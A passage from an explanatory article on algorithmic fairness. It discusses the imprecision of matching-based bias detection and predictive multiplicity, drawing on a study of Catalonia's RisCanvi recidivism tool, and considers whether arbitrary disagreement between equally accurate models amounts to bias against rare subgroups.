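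This is the kind of offsetting treatment that a comparison of women with men misses. But the 715 women also had much less experience than their counterparts, so some of those rejections may have been justified. Choosing how to match people therefore again requires deciding which differences are legitimate. The matching is also imprecise. When Black and colleagues applied it to two identical populations of 10,000, where a perfect match would have flagged no one, it flagged 315 people. Errors on that scale would hide a penalty on ten older single mothers.

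### Equally accurate models that disagree

A person's score can also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the person. Training usually involves some randomness, and developers make many small decisions about data and settings, so the final model is often one of many that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

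Two equally accurate models can treat the same person differently because they can make the same number of mistakes about different people. If two models are each wrong about 20 of 100 applicants, they could agree about everyone or disagree about as many as 40. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that relying on any single diagnostic model meant some patients' results depended on a random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices.

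The disagreement isn't always severe. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will return to prison. Using records of 17,542 releases, they trained many simple models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. They measured agreement by self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random give a person the same prediction. A person's self-consistency is 0.5 if the models split evenly, and 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²) if 90% of them predict that the person will reoffend. The models agreed substantially more than the theoretical worst case, even when they gave the same inputs quite different weights.

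Where the models still disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of them predicts. This resolves the uncertainty in the prisoner's favour, and two people with identical records always get the same result. But the rule labels someone high-risk only if every model does, so it will miss at least as many future reoffenders as any single model in the set. An outside audit had already criticised RisCanvi for missing too many.

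Group fairness requirements may increase the disagreement. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites earlier research in which such requirements made individual predictions more arbitrary, and evidence that the people affected consider this arbitrariness unfair.

### Whether arbitrary disagreement is bias

One view is that harm isn't bias if a different random seed would have harmed different people, because the training method doesn't consistently disadvantage anyone. Multiplicity can even help reduce bias, because a developer with many equally accurate models can choose the one that treats groups most equally. Singh and Castillo searched for such models and found some with smaller gaps in error rates than the tool in use.

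The other answer focuses on the person who gets the low score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, summarises the objection that a decision is hard to justify on its merits if an equally defensible model would have decided differently, and that the individual bears the consequences. The bad luck doesn't average out if an organisation uses the same model for years, because anyone with the same characteristics will get the same low score. If many employers share the model, these people can face systemic rejection.

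A training method can be unbiased and still produce a biased model. Suppose chance leads one version of a hiring model to penalise older single mothers who moved recently. Once an employer starts using that version, the model will penalise the next ten such women too. This consistency distinguishes a bias from a random error. If the penalty has no justification, it is a diffuse bias, even though it began as an accident.

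Models have few examples of people with rare combinations of traits to learn from, so their predictions are likely to differ most for these people. They would then face more arbitrary decisions than others, whichever version the employer picked.

An employer can investigate this by retraining its model many times and comparing the scores the same ten women get from each version. If the scores vary widely, the penalty in the current version is probably an accident, and averaging several models would reduce it. If nearly every version gives them low scores, the cause is the data or the training method. Retraining can't show whether those low scores are deserved, because that depends on how well such women do the job.
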